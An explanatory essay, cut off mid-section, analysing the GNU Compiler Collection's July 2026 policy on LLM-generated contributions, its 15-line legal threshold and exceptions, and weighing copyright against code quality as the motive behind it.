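# Copyright and code quality as explanations of GCC's 2026 ban on AI-written code

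## What GCC decided in July 2026

The GNU Compiler Collection (GCC) is a free compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. It handles C, C++, Ada and several other languages, and developers use it to build much of the software on Linux systems. On 29 July 2026, GCC announced that it would decline "legally significant" contributions that contain, or derive from, the output of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that writes text and code. The policy contains no reason for the rule, and press outlets and developers offered different explanations. Some pointed to the uncertain copyright status of AI-written code, others to its poor quality. The term "legally significant" comes from the GNU Project's long-standing approach to copyright, so either explanation is hard to judge without knowing how code gets into GCC.

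### How GCC takes in code

GCC is part of the GNU Project, which Richard Stallman launched in 1983 to write a complete operating system that anyone could use, study, change and share. Volunteers and programmers paid by their employers write GCC's code. A steering committee sets policy and appoints maintainers, who review contributions to particular parts of the compiler and decide whether to accept them.

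Contributors email a proposed change, or patch, to a public list, with a description of the problem and usually some tests. GCC's guide for contributors says that before submitting a change to the C or C++ front end (the part that reads source code in those languages), they must build the whole compiler on at least one kind of machine, run every test suite, and compare the results with those from before the patch.

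GCC also has legal requirements, which follow from its licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL). Copyright law forbids people to copy and distribute a program without the copyright holder's permission. The GPL gives everyone that permission on conditions, mainly that anyone who distributes the program, changed or unchanged, must offer the source code and pass on the same freedoms. If a company ships a modified GCC and withholds the source, it loses its permission and the copyright holder can sue, so the GPL depends on somebody holding a copyright.

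GCC prefers that the Free Software Foundation (FSF), the charity Stallman founded to support GNU, own the copyright to large contributions. Contributors transfer it by signing a copyright assignment. As the GNU Project's *Copyright Papers* explains, this gives the FSF a clear right to distribute the package and the standing to defend its GPL status in court. It also allows the FSF to grant exceptions to the licence or move the code to a newer version of it. Since an employer may own what a programmer writes at work, the FSF may ask the employer to sign a disclaimer. If the employer has a valid claim, the programmer has nothing to assign, so the employer must sign the assignment instead.

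Under the same GNU guidelines, a contributor who doesn't want to assign copyright can sign a disclaimer that puts the change in the public domain. The disclaimer is enough for the FSF to use the text, but the FSF prefers assignment for larger changes because it can enforce the GPL for the new text only if it has been assigned the copyright.

GCC also accepts a lighter alternative to copyright assignment, the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). This is a short standard statement in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. They do so by adding a "Signed-off-by:" line with their name to the patch. The contributor, or the contributor's employer, keeps the copyright, and GCC relies on the contributor's word about where the code came from. Small changes need neither an assignment nor a DCO certification.

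### From a patch to a policy

LLM-written code reached GCC before the project had any rule about it. A 123-line patch made with GPT-5-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, arrived in December 2025. On 14 March 2026, a developer posting as Jerry D asked on the GCC mailing list whether the project had a policy. Jerry D wrote that some LLM services seemed to be getting very good at generating bug fixes but could also add unrelated lines. Jeffrey Law answered the same day that the steering committee was trying to work out a good policy.

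A month later Richard Earnshaw pointed to the rules the Linux kernel project had recently adopted and asked whether GCC had made any more progress. Jonathan Wakely replied that he and Carlos O'Donell had prepared a draft. They proposed, on legal grounds, to refuse AI-generated code and to allow AI only for assistance, generating ideas and testing. Wakely added that the steering committee was also looking into the question and that the FSF was working on its own policies.

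The draft met some resistance. A contributor signing as Chris wrote that AI tools, under their direction, had produced a substantial part of their recent GCC work, and that in some cases the tools had done more than suggest ideas. Chris had reviewed, tested and signed off the patches, and doubted that so many bugs could have been fixed so quickly without the tools. Chris warned that too strict a rule would deprive GCC of an accountable way of working that had served it well.

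On 24 April, the steering committee approved a working group led by Wakely, whom heise's *AI Slop or better code* identifies as a Red Hat employee. On the group's page, GCC (2026) listed three other volunteers: Sudakshina Das, Jason Merrill and O'Donell, who hoped for a common policy across the GNU Toolchain (GCC and the programs that developers use alongside it). By July the group also included Joel Sherrill, Sam James, Robin Dapp and Arthur Cohen, according to unclestephen's report on the Russian site Linux.org.ru, *Проект GCC отказался принимать значимые фрагменты кода, созданные нейросетями* (2026).

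The group had three months for an initial assessment. It was to draft a preliminary policy for the steering committee and consider whether GCC should publish something simpler right away, such as a statement that assistive technologies based on LLMs were fine. It also aimed to write up its reasoning, with outside references, because the justification was "as important as the policy itself". On 27 April, the last date in the page's log, the assessment section held only a placeholder. The policy page that GCC published in July has no assessment section, which is a large part of why people have had to guess at the motive.

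Meanwhile, the wider GNU Project was working on the same question. Human Emacs (2026), a declaration by users of the GNU text editor Emacs who oppose LLM contributions to it, quotes a March 2026 message from the Emacs developers' list. According to the message, Emacs would accept no LLM-generated code "as a precaution" until GNU made a decision covering all its packages. The GCC working group discussed an email from Stallman about AI policies for GNU projects at its first meeting. GCC Newspaper's *AI Policy Working Group Met* (2026), a digest of the mailing list, gives the email's subject but not its contents, so it does not show whether Stallman pushed GCC towards the rule it adopted. It also reports that the group aimed to deliver recommendations by the end of June.

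The steering committee accepted a policy, and David Edelsohn announced it on the GCC mailing list on 29 July, three months and five days after the group's approval. The list's *July 2026 Archives by date* shows thirteen replies by the end of the month from seven people, including Wakely, James and Cohen from the working group. Richard Biener wrote the most, with four.

### The core rule and the 15-line threshold

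GCC's short *AI Policy* opens by acknowledging that people hold strong and varied opinions about LLMs. It asks everyone to be respectful and kind, to presume that contributors act in good faith, and to help those who have not yet followed the rules understand how to do so. Its core rule is that GCC declines, "for the time being", any legally significant contribution that includes or derives from LLM-generated content.

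The part about derivation extends the rule well beyond copying and pasting. Borisov, in *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code*, interprets it as covering code that a human later edited or rewrote, if the final version is still based on the model's output. A contributor cannot clean up a large LLM-written implementation by hand and then present it as original work. The Linux.org.ru report gives the same interpretation. GCC has not said how much rewriting it takes before code no longer counts as derived from a model's output.

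The policy page also doesn't define "legally significant". The phrase comes from the GNU Project's guidelines for maintainers, and It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly* interprets it in that sense. The GNU Project's *Legally Significant Changes* sets the threshold at around 15 lines of code or text, including documentation. The FSF needs copyright papers for changes above that threshold in packages it owns, while smaller changes are too slight for copyright to matter.

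A regular series of repeated changes is insignificant no matter how long it is, so a contributor can rename a symbol in four hundred places without crossing the threshold. Bug reports do not count, and neither do ideas, which copyright does not cover. But small changes by one person add up. Suppose someone contributes 6 lines in January, 5 in March and 7 in June. Each patch is insignificant on its own, but the total is 18 lines, so the maintainer should get papers covering all three before installing the last one. To keep track, maintainers write "(tiny change)" beside the contributor's name in the change log, and search the log for that person's earlier patches when a new one arrives.

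The GNU Project wrote this adding-up rule to settle who has to sign papers, and it fits awkwardly into an AI policy. Any regular GCC developer passed 15 lines long ago. If everything they have ever contributed counts towards the total, their next two-line fix from an LLM is significant and GCC must decline it. The allowance for small changes would then help almost nobody except newcomers, which is very unlikely to be the intention. It seems more sensible to count only the LLM-generated lines from each person. It's FOSS may have had that count in mind when it warned that enough small edits from the same person can reach the threshold. The policy doesn't specify how to count, so a strict maintainer could cite the guidelines to include all of a developer's contributions.

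### Exceptions, disclosure and permitted uses

Maintainers are "free to accept" legally insignificant contributions from an LLM if these meet the usual requirements and are clearly marked. This wording gives contributors no right to insist on acceptance. The policy is somewhat looser than the draft Wakely described in April, which would have excluded AI-generated code altogether.

Test cases have a wider exception, which lets maintainers accept them even when they are legally significant and written entirely by an LLM. A compiler test is usually a small program that reproduces a bug or checks some behaviour, and GCC has many of them because the project expects bug fixes to include a test where possible. The blog summary *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (lechynte.srht.site, 2026) attributes the exception to bad tests being much easier to remove later than bad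 code.

The policy does not cover code that belongs primarily to another project and that GCC imports for convenience or out of necessity. GCC gives the example of libsanitizer, a library that helps programs detect memory errors as they run. It comes from LLVM, another compiler project. According to It's FOSS, LLVM lets contributors use any AI tool if they disclose it, can answer questions about the submission and take full responsibility for it. GCC can therefore still distribute LLM-written code if another project accepted it first.

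Any contribution that contains permitted LLM content must disclose it with an "Assisted-by:" line in the commit message, the note that stays attached to a change in the project's history. This applies to three-line fixes as well as long tests. Wakely and O'Donell had already chosen this label over "Co-authored-by:" in their draft.

The policy also requires humans to be responsible at each step. The person who submits a change must understand it and be ready to answer questions about it, and a human must decide whether to include it. Only a human may add the "Signed-off-by:" line that certifies the DCO, and an LLM may not commit code to the repository. A developer therefore cannot set an AI agent to write, submit and merge patches unattended, even if every patch is tiny.

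The section on personal use has two paragraphs, with different conditions. One covers tools that help people work with their own computers: screen readers, text-to-speech, direct translation, and spelling and grammar help. Contributors only have to verify the output of these tools. Read literally, this lets some machine-written wording into GCC, because a corrected sentence in a manual or a code comment is part of the contribution. The other paragraph covers research, analysis, finding and reporting bugs, debugging, and reviewing patches, but only if the output stays out of the contribution. If a contributor includes it, the rest of the policy applies. The policy also says that nobody should send LLM output verbatim in a bug report without due consideration, and that an LLM may support but not replace a human's review of a patch.

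In the last section, GCC says it expects the policy to evolve with the community or when the GNU Project updates its overall position. GCC will review the policy by the start of 2027. It also released the text under CC0, a public-domain dedication, so other projects can copy it.

### Six contributions under the rule

The table sorts six hypothetical submissions, all arriving after 29 July 2026. The 123-line entry is the December 2025 patch as if it had arrived after that date, assuming its lines are compiler code and not tests.

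| Contribution | Result | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-line bug fix from an LLM, marked "Assisted-by:" | A maintainer may accept it | Legally insignificant changes |
| The 123-line GPT-5-Codex patch | GCC declines it | Core rule |
| A long LLM patch that the contributor has rewritten by hand | GCC declines it if the result still derives from the LLM's code | Core rule, derived content |
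| A 200-line test case from an LLM, marked "Assisted-by:" | A maintainer may accept it | Test-case exception |
| A hand-written fix for a bug that an LLM found | The ordinary rules apply | Permitted use for bug discovery |
| An update to libsanitizer imported from LLVM | The policy does not apply | Imported code |

The 10-line fix is acceptable only if the same person has contributed little other LLM-generated code. A second 10-line fix would bring that person's total to 20 lines, and a maintainer who follows the GNU guidelines should then treat the pair as significant. The 123-line patch is about eight times the threshold, so it is significant by any plausible way of counting, unless it consisted of one mechanical change repeated throughout. Disclosure and careful testing would not make it acceptable. The policy has no exception for large patches whose human submitter understands every line,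 which is roughly how Chris had described the AI-assisted work that GCC had been accepting.

Rewritten patches are hard to classify. If a contributor starts from the LLM's 80 lines, renames the variables, reorders a loop and tightens the comments, the result still derives from LLM output, and GCC declines it. If the contributor instead reads the LLM's explanation of the bug and then writes a fix from their own understanding of the compiler, that looks like permitted research, and under the GNU guidelines an idea without text is not a copyright contribution. Many real patches will fall between these cases because the contributor has seen the generated code and partly remembers it. A maintainer usually cannot tell from the finished patch which of these happened and has to rely on what the contributor reports.

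The AI rule allows the 200-line test, but because the test is a significant contribution, a human must still certify the DCO for it or have a copyright assignment on file. The hand-written fix needs no "Assisted-by:" line because it contains no LLM-generated content. If its author adds an LLM-written test to the same patch, GCC can accept both together, but the commit message must disclose the LLM use.

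## How outlets explained the ban, and what the policy text supports

GCC gave no reason for its rule, so every outlet that offered one had to infer it. Some relied on the wording of the policy, some on what other projects had said about their own bans, and some on the general complaint that AI-written code is bad. The outlets mostly agree on what GCC decided but differ considerably on why. Their reports are evidence only of how people explained the ban, and the policy itself and what GCC's developers wrote are better evidence of GCC's own reasons.

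### Poor code as the explanation

According to the headline of *GCC adopte une politique interdisant les contributions de code* on Developpez.com, a French site for programmers, GCC has banned contributions of at least 15 lines from AI tools, and similar decisions are following one another across the industry because of poor code quality. The summary underneath describes GCC's decision accurately, including the phrase "legally significant", the rare exceptions and the review due in early 2027. It then lists GCC with Zig (a programming language), Ladybird (a web browser) and Godot (a game engine), and gives the poor quality of AI-generated code as the recurring reason.

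Taken literally, this is a claim about a trend, and neither the headline nor the summary attributes a complaint about bad code to GCC itself. But a reader who sees GCC and poor quality in the same headline will naturally connect them. The headline also replaces "legally significant" with the number 15, which hides the number's legal basis. A ban on anything over 15 lines then looks like an ordinary limit on how much machine-written code a project will tolerate.

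The other projects on the list do not share one motive either. Zig's creator objects to lower code quality and weaker ties between contributors, according to InfoQ's *Andrew Kelley Interview* (2026). The Godot Foundation's main complaint in *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) was a shortage of reviewers. Developpez.com's own *Le navigateur Ladybird met fin aux pull requests publiques* attributed Ladybird's decision to worries about AI and security. So even if GCC belonged on the list, that would not show that bad code was the reason for its ban.

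The German site heise connected GCC with bad AI code three months before GCC had a policy. Its April report on the working group used "AI slop", a common term for low-quality machine output, in the headline. heise wrote that many open-source projects were complaining of a growing burden of slop. It explained that coding tools help experienced developers but also let people with no programming knowledge produce code that seems to work but often misses a project's requirements or contains vulnerabilities. It added that the Linux Foundation had raised $12.5 million in March from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies to help maintainers handle the increase in AI-generated code.

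All of this was about open source in general, and heise took its point about slop from that wider debate, not from GCC. Its claims about GCC itself were much milder. It reported that the project had received some code made partly or entirely with LLMs, and that some contributors wanted to know if this was allowed. This matches the working group's page, where GCC defined the problem as contributors needing guidance. As background, the page mentions that the Linux kernel, QEMU (a program that emulates other computers) and whole Linux distributions had already published preliminary policies. It doesn't mention slop, bad patches or overworked reviewers. This omission is only weak evidence against the quality explanation, since the page was an early draft with several empty sections.

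### Copyright as the explanation

On the Russian site Linux.org.ru, unclestephen drew the opposite conclusion on the afternoon of the announcement. *Проект GCC отказался принимать значимые фрагменты кода, созданные нейросетями* explains "legally significant" as meaning fragments independent and original enough that copyright might cover them. Judging by the wording, unclestephen wrote, the developers worry above all about where the code came from and whether they can lawfully distribute it as part of GCC, "and not only" about its quality. The post is careful to present the motive as an inference from the text and to leave room for quality as a further concern.

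The same report contains a stronger claim, that the steering committee warned it would revise the policy as the tools develop and the legal status of their output becomes clearer. If the committee did say this, it would be the closest thing to an official motive for the ban. The policy page is vaguer, with no mention of better tools or clearer law as grounds for a change. Because the committee adopted that page, it deserves more weight than a second-hand paraphrase.

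Borisov's report on the site Linuxiac doesn't state a motive for the ban, but its wording strongly implies copyright. Where GCC wrote "legally significant", Borisov wrote "copyright-significant", and he described the rule as rejecting copyright-protected LLM material. However, one of the main legal worries about LLM output is that nobody holds copyright in it. If that is right, a ban on copyright-protected LLM output would ban almost nothing. GCC's term avoids this problem because the GNU threshold depends on the size of a change, so a maintainer can apply it without first deciding whether anyone owns the code.

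Borisov's wording then shaped a much larger discussion on the news site Slashdot, which carried the report on 30 July and drew 121 comments. The first highly rated comment quoted the sentence containing "copyright-significant" and asked if there wasn't serious doubt that LLM code can be copyrighted. Replies under Borisov's report took up the legal question, and some doubted that anyone would win a lawsuit over it. Slashdot's readers were mostly responding to a word Borisov had supplied, so their comments aren't independent support for the copyright explanation.

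Two of the comments are still useful because they suggest motives that fit neither explanation exactly. A commenter posting as Nurgled argued that projects usually adopt such policies to shift liability. If a rights holder later complains about LLM code in GCC, the project can point to a clear rule and say the contributor broke it. This motive is legal, but a project could have it without taking a view on whether AI-written code can have an owner. Another commenter pointed out that GCC is largely complete, so stability matters more than speed. That would limit what GCC gains from LLM code, even if the code were fairly good.

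A blog post published on lechynte.srht.site on 1 August gives the firmest statement of the copyright explanation, calling copyright "the real driver" of the policy. It argues that the GPL works through copyright, so a contribution with no human author weakens the project's ability to enforce its licence. It also says that GCC reused GNU's 15-line threshold because the legal question is the same, whether a contribution has a human author who can hold copyright in it. The post ends by calling the policy a "legal and responsibility decision", which is broader than copyright alone. It draws on the US Copyright Office's report and the public discussion at LWN, a Linux news site, and states as fact what unclestephen had offered as an interpretation of the policy text.

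None of these writers mentions Wakely's April message to the GCC mailing list, in which he defended the working draft on legal grounds. They based their conclusions about copyright on the wording of the July policy. Their reading is more credible because it matches the earlier reasoning of Wakely, one of the policy's main authors, although the word "legally" in the central rule was a large hint.

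Some reports gave no reason for the ban. Ground News' *gcc project decides ai policy* (2026), which summarises an article in the German Linux-Magazin, covers the general ban and the exception for tests. It describes the policy as excluding all submissions generated by a language model and omits the threshold, which is the main clue to the reason for the ban.

### The comparison with Codeberg

It's FOSS explained the 15-line threshold as the point where copyright starts to apply, but did not say that GCC had acted because of copyright. It placed GCC between LLVM, which has a human-in-the-loop policy, and Codeberg, which has a ban, and judged GCC closer to Codeberg. The comparison is reasonable as a ranking of strictness but misleading as a guide to motive, because Codeberg's decision was about a different issue.

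Codeberg is a German non-profit association that hosts free-software projects. Its members voted on two motions over 14 days in July. The first committed Codeberg not to use its users' code or data to train LLMs. The second changed the terms of use to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects, which are built mostly by prompting an AI. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) reports that about half of the active members took part, with 358 votes for the second motion, 144 against (about 71 percent in favor, excluding abstentions) and 14 abstentions. It's FOSS reported this count for both motions, but it applies to the second.

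Many of the reasons Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues give in their post concern the cost of running a hosting service. Companies collecting training data send crawlers that try to read every page on Codeberg, including every filtered view of a list of bugs, and each request triggers resource-intensive database queries. Lone developers using LLMs run heavy automated tests and publish frequent, large releases for projects with almost no users. The price of one type of storage drive had risen to 3,700 euros from the 700 euros Codeberg paid some years earlier. Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues also argue that LLMs endanger the collaboration on which free software depends.

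A patch to GCC creates almost none of these costs, because it arrives by email and, if a maintainer accepts it, adds some lines to an existing repository. The two decisions also differ in scope. Codeberg's rule applies to whole projects, so it doesn't seem to cover a long LLM-written patch to a mainly human-written program hosted there, whereas GCC would decline the same patch. Codeberg's members also endorsed the general judgement that these technologies are incompatible with responsibly creating free software, while GCC's steering committee adopted a text that starts by acknowledging a wide range of opinions and takes no position between them.

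### Testing the policy clause by clause

A more direct approach is to compare each clause with what GCC would probably have written if it had been concerned only about copyright, or only about bad code. The table does this for the main provisions.

| What GCC decided | Expected if the reason is copyright | Expected if the reason is quality | Closer fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM changes under about 15 lines may enter | Yes, copyright seldom matters at that size | No, a short change can break a compiler | Copyright |
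| Code derived from LLM output stays out even after a human edits it | Yes, edited code can keep its legal problem | No, editing is how programmers repair bad code | Copyright |
| Only a human may certify the DCO | Yes, the certificate is a statement about rights | Of little relevance | Copyright |
| The submitter must understand the change and answer questions | Of little relevance | Yes | Quality and responsibility |
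| A human decides what goes in, and an LLM may not commit code | Of little relevance | Yes | Quality and responsibility |
| Commit messages must disclose LLM content | Yes, the project may need to find it later | Yes, reviewers may want to check it harder | Both |
| LLMs may help with research, debugging and finding bugs if their output stays out | Yes, ideas carry no copyright | Only with safeguards | Copyright, with some quality safeguards |
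| LLM-written tests of any length may enter | No, they raise the same ownership questions | Partly, since a bad test does less damage | Neither neatly |
| Imported code is exempt | No, GCC still distributes it | No, its bugs still reach GCC's users | Neither |

The length threshold is the strongest evidence for the copyright explanation. Even a very small change can introduce a compiler bug. Suppose GCC removes array bounds checks that it can prove are unnecessary, and a patch changes one comparison in that proof from "less than" to "less than or equal to". GCC will still build and most programs will still work, but a few will lose a check they needed. A committee worried mainly about such errors would have no reason to accept three-line LLM patches and refuse thirty-line ones. It would more likely refuse LLM code of any length in the riskiest parts of the compiler and allow more of it elsewhere.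 GCC's policy applies the same rules to every part of the compiler except the tests.

The GNU definition would be a strange choice for maintainers who only wanted to reduce the review burden, the time they spend checking contributions. Overworked maintainers might want a size limit because longer patches take longer to read, but the GNU definition exempts repetitive changes of any length. It also adds together a person's separate patches over months or years, and that total matters for keeping track of copyright papers, not for reviewing the current patch.

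The choice of size limit is much easier to explain if the committee was thinking about copyright, but that doesn't prove copyright was the motive. The committee may have borrowed the limit to save time, because it was the one GNU contributors already knew, and GCC hasn't said how much of the GNU definition it meant to adopt.

A policy based on copyright concerns doesn't have to use a line count, though. lechynte.srht.site describes a draft policy from Guix, GNU's package manager, that would have barred "creative" AI output and accepted the rest, such as mechanical conversions and package metadata. This is closer to the real legal test than a 15-line threshold, because copyright protects original expression and a patch's length doesn't determine whether it is original. The proposal, which did not pass, would also have required reviewers to judge the originality of each patch, which is much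 harder than counting lines.

The rule on derived code also supports the copyright explanation. If the problem with LLM code were its quality, a skilled programmer could rewrite the bad parts, and GCC would have no reason to care how the patch began. But if the LLM has reproduced someone else's code, renaming the variables and tidying the loops doesn't remove that person's claim, because copyright also covers adaptations. The rule seems to be more about where code came from than about the other legal worry, that LLM code has no owner, since a person who rewrites it heavily adds work of their own.

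There is also a practical, non-legal reason for the derived-code rule. Contributors will nearly always say that they have cleaned up the generated code, and a maintainer can't easily check how thoroughly. Refusing the code outright avoids that dispute. This would make sense for a project short of reviewers, although such a project would presumably want to avoid the same dispute over 14-line patches.

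The clauses on human responsibility are the best evidence for the code-quality explanation. They require submitters to understand their changes and be able to answer questions about them. GCC would have little reason to require this for copyright purposes, because a person can have every right to submit code without understanding it. The requirement makes much more sense as a way to avoid bad or abandoned code. In the LWN discussion that lechynte.srht.site summarises, wtarreau, a developer of the network software HAProxy, said the real issue with AI contributions was who would respond to future bug reports. When submissions come from throwaway accounts, that work falls to the project.

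But GCC applies the requirement to all contributions, including those written entirely by humans, so it can't explain why GCC treats long LLM patches differently. If the committee had wanted only to keep out code that nobody understood, it could have stopped at that requirement, as LLVM more or less did. GCC also refuses long LLM patches from people who understand every line, which needs a further explanation. Maintainers may not trust claims of understanding, in which case the ban would be a cruder but more reliable filter for quality. Copyright is another possible reason, and it would also explain where GCC set the limit.

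The uses of LLMs that GCC permits give some support to both explanations. GCC lets an LLM find a bug, explain it and suggest a remedy, provided that a human writes the patch. A project worried only about copyright could allow this, because copyright does not protect ideas. A project worried about its maintainers' time would be more cautious, because LLMs can produce false bug reports as easily as bad patches, and somebody has to try to reproduce each reported bug. GCC's safeguards on bug reports and patch review are light, but they reflect a concern with quality, and they apply to uses that raise no copyright problem.

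The disclosure line fits either reason, copyright or code quality. If a court ruled against LLM-generated code, maintainers could search the project's history for "Assisted-by:" to find the code they had to replace, as long as contributors had been honest. The same search would let them check whether LLM-assisted changes had caused more bugs than others.

The policy text supports both explanations, but for different clauses. The clauses that decide which LLM code GCC refuses follow copyright fairly closely, while those on understanding, reviewing and committing code concern quality and responsibility. The text therefore supports copyright much more than code quality as the reason GCC refuses a well-tested 100-line patch from an experienced developer.

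### Why tests and imported code are different

The exception for tests weakens the copyright explanation. A 200-line test raises the same ownership questions as 200 lines of the compiler, so if LLM output were too legally risky to accept in the compiler, it would be too risky in the test suite as well.

The explanation in lechynte.srht.site, that bad tests are easier to remove than bad code, fits either copyright or code quality as the reason for the ban. Developers build new parts of a compiler on top of old ones, so after a few years it can be very hard to remove an optimisation without disturbing other code. A test usually stands alone, so if it turns out to be wrong or a rights holder objects to it, a maintainer can delete the file without changing how the compiler works. GCC then stops checking for one particular bug until someone writes a replacement.

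Six weeks before the announcement, GCC's developers had discussed another justification for exempting tests. In *Nominations for Anthropic’s Claude for Open Source program*, a message of 16 June on the mailing list of GDB (the GNU debugger), Myers (2026) quotes Siddhesh Poyarekar, who thought an exemption was "probably not that big a deal" because developers had routinely taken tests from Bugzilla, the bug tracker, without much regard for who owned the copyright. Users who report a compiler bug usually attach a small program that triggers it, and a developer who fixes the bug can turn that program into a test. The project therefore already had tests with unclear ownership, and LLM-written tests would add to a risk that had existed for years.

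This helps in working out the motive. Poyarekar answered a copyright objection by pointing to existing practice. He apparently assumed that the concern about LLM-generated tests would be who owned them, and he did not mention their quality. But he was one participant in an informal exchange and was not a known member of the working group, so the group may have adopted the exception for a different reason.

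A committee concerned with quality might also have exempted tests. A faulty test can waste a developer's time or make wrong behaviour look correct, but it can't introduce bugs into the programs that GCC compiles. Many projects also have too few volunteers to write tests. But a committee concerned only with quality would have had reason to limit how many LLM-written tests a person can submit, since maintainers have to read those too, and GCC set no such limit.

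The policy comes close to giving a reason for exempting imported code when it says the code "does not primarily belong to the GCC project". That reason concerns who controls the code and has little to do with risk. GCC still passes on to its users any bugs and legal problems that LLVM has let into libsanitizer, so a strict rule based on either copyright or quality would have to cover that code. But GCC's maintainers did not review the original patches and usually can't tell which lines came from an LLM. To refuse those lines, they would have to stop updating the library or maintain their own version.

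The exemption for imported code weakens the copyright explanation slightly less than it weakens the quality explanation. The FSF doesn't own imported code, so lines in libsanitizer that nobody owns don't reduce the copyright it could enforce. But a crash in the library is just as bad for the user whichever project wrote it.

Also in the June exchange, Myers replied to Poyarekar by asking about non-native speakers who use LLMs to help translate their comments into English. The July policy allows this, which is consistent with both the copyright and code-quality explanations. The contributor wrote the original sentence, so authorship is less of a concern, and can check whether the translation matches what they meant. Allowing translation is also fairer, because GCC's developers work in English and a ban on translation tools would most affect capable compiler developers who are less fluent in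 it.

### The July replies and the missing assessment

The announcement got a fairly quiet reception on GCC's own list. The announcement and its thirteen replies made up 14 of July's 184 messages, while a technical thread about one of the compiler's internal data structures had 21. Andrew Teylu was the first to reply to Edelsohn, followed by Richard Biener. Three members of the working group that drafted the rule wrote six of the replies (Wakely three, James two and Cohen one). Later in the thread Biener and Wakely took turns posting, which looks like questions and answers about how the rule works. The GCC mailing list index records only senders and subject lines, so it cannot show whether anybody asked the drafters for the reason behind the rule.

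GCC does not appear to have published the written justification that the working group had called as important as the policy. In a May 2026 copy of the group's page, the assessment and recommendation sections contain only "TODO". GCC Newspaper reported that the chair intended to send summaries of the group's discussions to the mailing list, so some of the reasoning may be there.

The group may have run out of time. On 15 June, O'Donell wrote that he would be happy to have a temporary policy of "no LLM contributions accepted" while the group made a first draft. That was two weeks before the group's target for delivering recommendations and about six weeks before the announcement. A legal assessment with references takes much longer to write than a one-page rule, particularly for compiler developers.

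The members may also have agreed on a rule more easily than on a reason for it. Someone who worries about the GPL, someone tired of reviewing long patches and someone who dislikes LLMs altogether can all vote for the same text. To write a justification, they would have to choose among their concerns, or at least rank them. The policy's opening remark about strongly held and widely varying opinions suggests real differences, but it doesn't show that they delayed the assessment.

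The July text looks a lot like the simpler initial policy that GCC had considered releasing while another working group drafted a more detailed one. It fits on a page, applies "for the time being", and leaves open basic questions such as how to count the 15 lines. If GCC is following that plan, the review due by the start of 2027 would be the natural time to give a written justification.

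## The copyright reason: whether AI-written code can be protected by the GPL

GCC's main rule makes more sense as a response to copyright worries than to bad code, but those worries could be misplaced. If a programmer can own LLM-written code like any other code, or if GCC loses nothing when nobody owns it, then copyright is a weak reason for a ban, even if it was the committee's reason. US law is fairly clear about code that an LLM wrote with no human help. It is much less clear about patches from people like Chris, who prompt the LLM, test its code and often rewrite part of it. Other countries have different rules.

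### From human authorship to the GPL

The argument for keeping LLM code out goes like this:

1. The GPL has legal force only over code in which somebody holds a copyright.
2. Copyright requires a human author.
3. An LLM is not human, and a person who only tells it what to write does not become the author of the result. Purely LLM-written code may therefore have no owner from the moment it exists.
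4. Nobody can attach conditions to code that nobody owns. Anyone may copy those lines into a closed program, and neither the contributor nor the FSF can object, even if the file has a GPL notice at the top.
5. The loss accumulates. Each accepted patch adds lines that the GPL does not protect, and GCC cannot fix this later by asking the author to sign something, because there is no author. As developers replace old code with LLM code, the protected share shrinks, until a company could take most of the compiler and ignore the licence.

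People disagree most about how much of a program could lose copyright protection if part of it came from AI. In the Slashdot discussion of Borisov's report, a commenter posting as gweihir wrote that the GPL could "go out the window" if too much of a program came from an LLM. Damian made a stronger claim on the Haskell mailing list, in a debate about AI rules for GHC, a compiler for the Haskell language. According to some legal scholars, whom Damian did not name, a court might not recognise the copyright in a body of work once a significant amount of it came from AI, even if that amount was far from a majority. Tom made a much weaker claim on the same list, that "bits of GHC" might now be in the public domain.

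If Tom is right, GCC loses control over each LLM patch it accepts, but if Damian is right, enough of these patches could make it lose control over work that people have done since the 1980s.

### Wakely's grounds for the April draft

The draft policy that Wakely described in April relied on a short version of this argument. Under the draft, GCC would refuse AI-generated code on the grounds that its legal status is unclear, it is not copyrightable, and it does not meet the legal prerequisites for GCC contributions. In the same message, Wakely wrote that an LLM cannot give the DCO sign-off because its output is not copyrightable.

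Later messages on the GCC mailing list quote this explanation without the line naming its writer, but there is strong indirect evidence that Wakely wrote it. The writer was answering Earnshaw and referred to "Carlos and I", which rules out both Earnshaw and O'Donell. Biener also seems unlikely, since he asked for "Assisted-by:" lines as if the draft did not already require them. Wakely defended the draft on 17 April, writing on the list that the concern "isn't only" that nobody can copyright generated code. A week later he became head of the working group, with O'Donell as a volunteer. The one detail that doesn't fit is a message to the list expressing confidence in "Richard and Carlos" to find a good solution, but its writer was replying to Richard Biener and may have confused the names.

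The first two grounds don't quite fit together, because if AI-generated code is definitely not copyrightable, nobody owns it and its status is clear. Wakely may have meant that purely AI-generated code has no owner in the United States, while the status of mixed code, or of any AI code in other countries, is uncertain. That would be a fair summary of the law, but a weaker claim than he made in his message.

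The third ground depends on the purpose of GCC's legal prerequisites. The FSF prefers contributors to assign their copyright to it, and LLM code fits badly with that arrangement because a contributor can't assign a copyright that doesn't exist. But the GNU Project also lets contributors sign a disclaimer that puts a change in the public domain. It has therefore long accepted some code that nobody owns, so the lack of an owner can't by itself disqualify LLM code.

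However, a signed disclaimer makes the code's copyright status clear, because the signer gives up rights they would otherwise have. People who submit LLM code may have no rights to give up, and they can't be sure that nobody else has any.

The DCO raises a similar difficulty. Contributors who sign it certify that they created the work at least in part and have the right to submit it, that it is based on earlier work under a suitable licence, or that they received it from someone who made the same certification. A person who pasted an LLM's response to a one-sentence prompt into a patch has hardly created any of the code, and the LLM cannot certify anything. Contributors who restructured the response have a much better claim to have created it in part.

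Wakely's explanation of why an LLM can't sign seems slightly off. An LLM can't sign because it can't make a legal promise, and this would be true even if its output were fully copyrightable. The important question for GCC is whether the human who signs can honestly make the promise.

### What the United States protects

In January 2025 the US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress on copyright law, published a report on whether the output of generative AI can be copyrighted. It had collected more than 10,000 comments for its wider study of AI, and about half addressed this issue, according to the law firm Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*.

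The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) gives the Office's main conclusion that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". The word "expressive" matters because copyright does not cover ideas.

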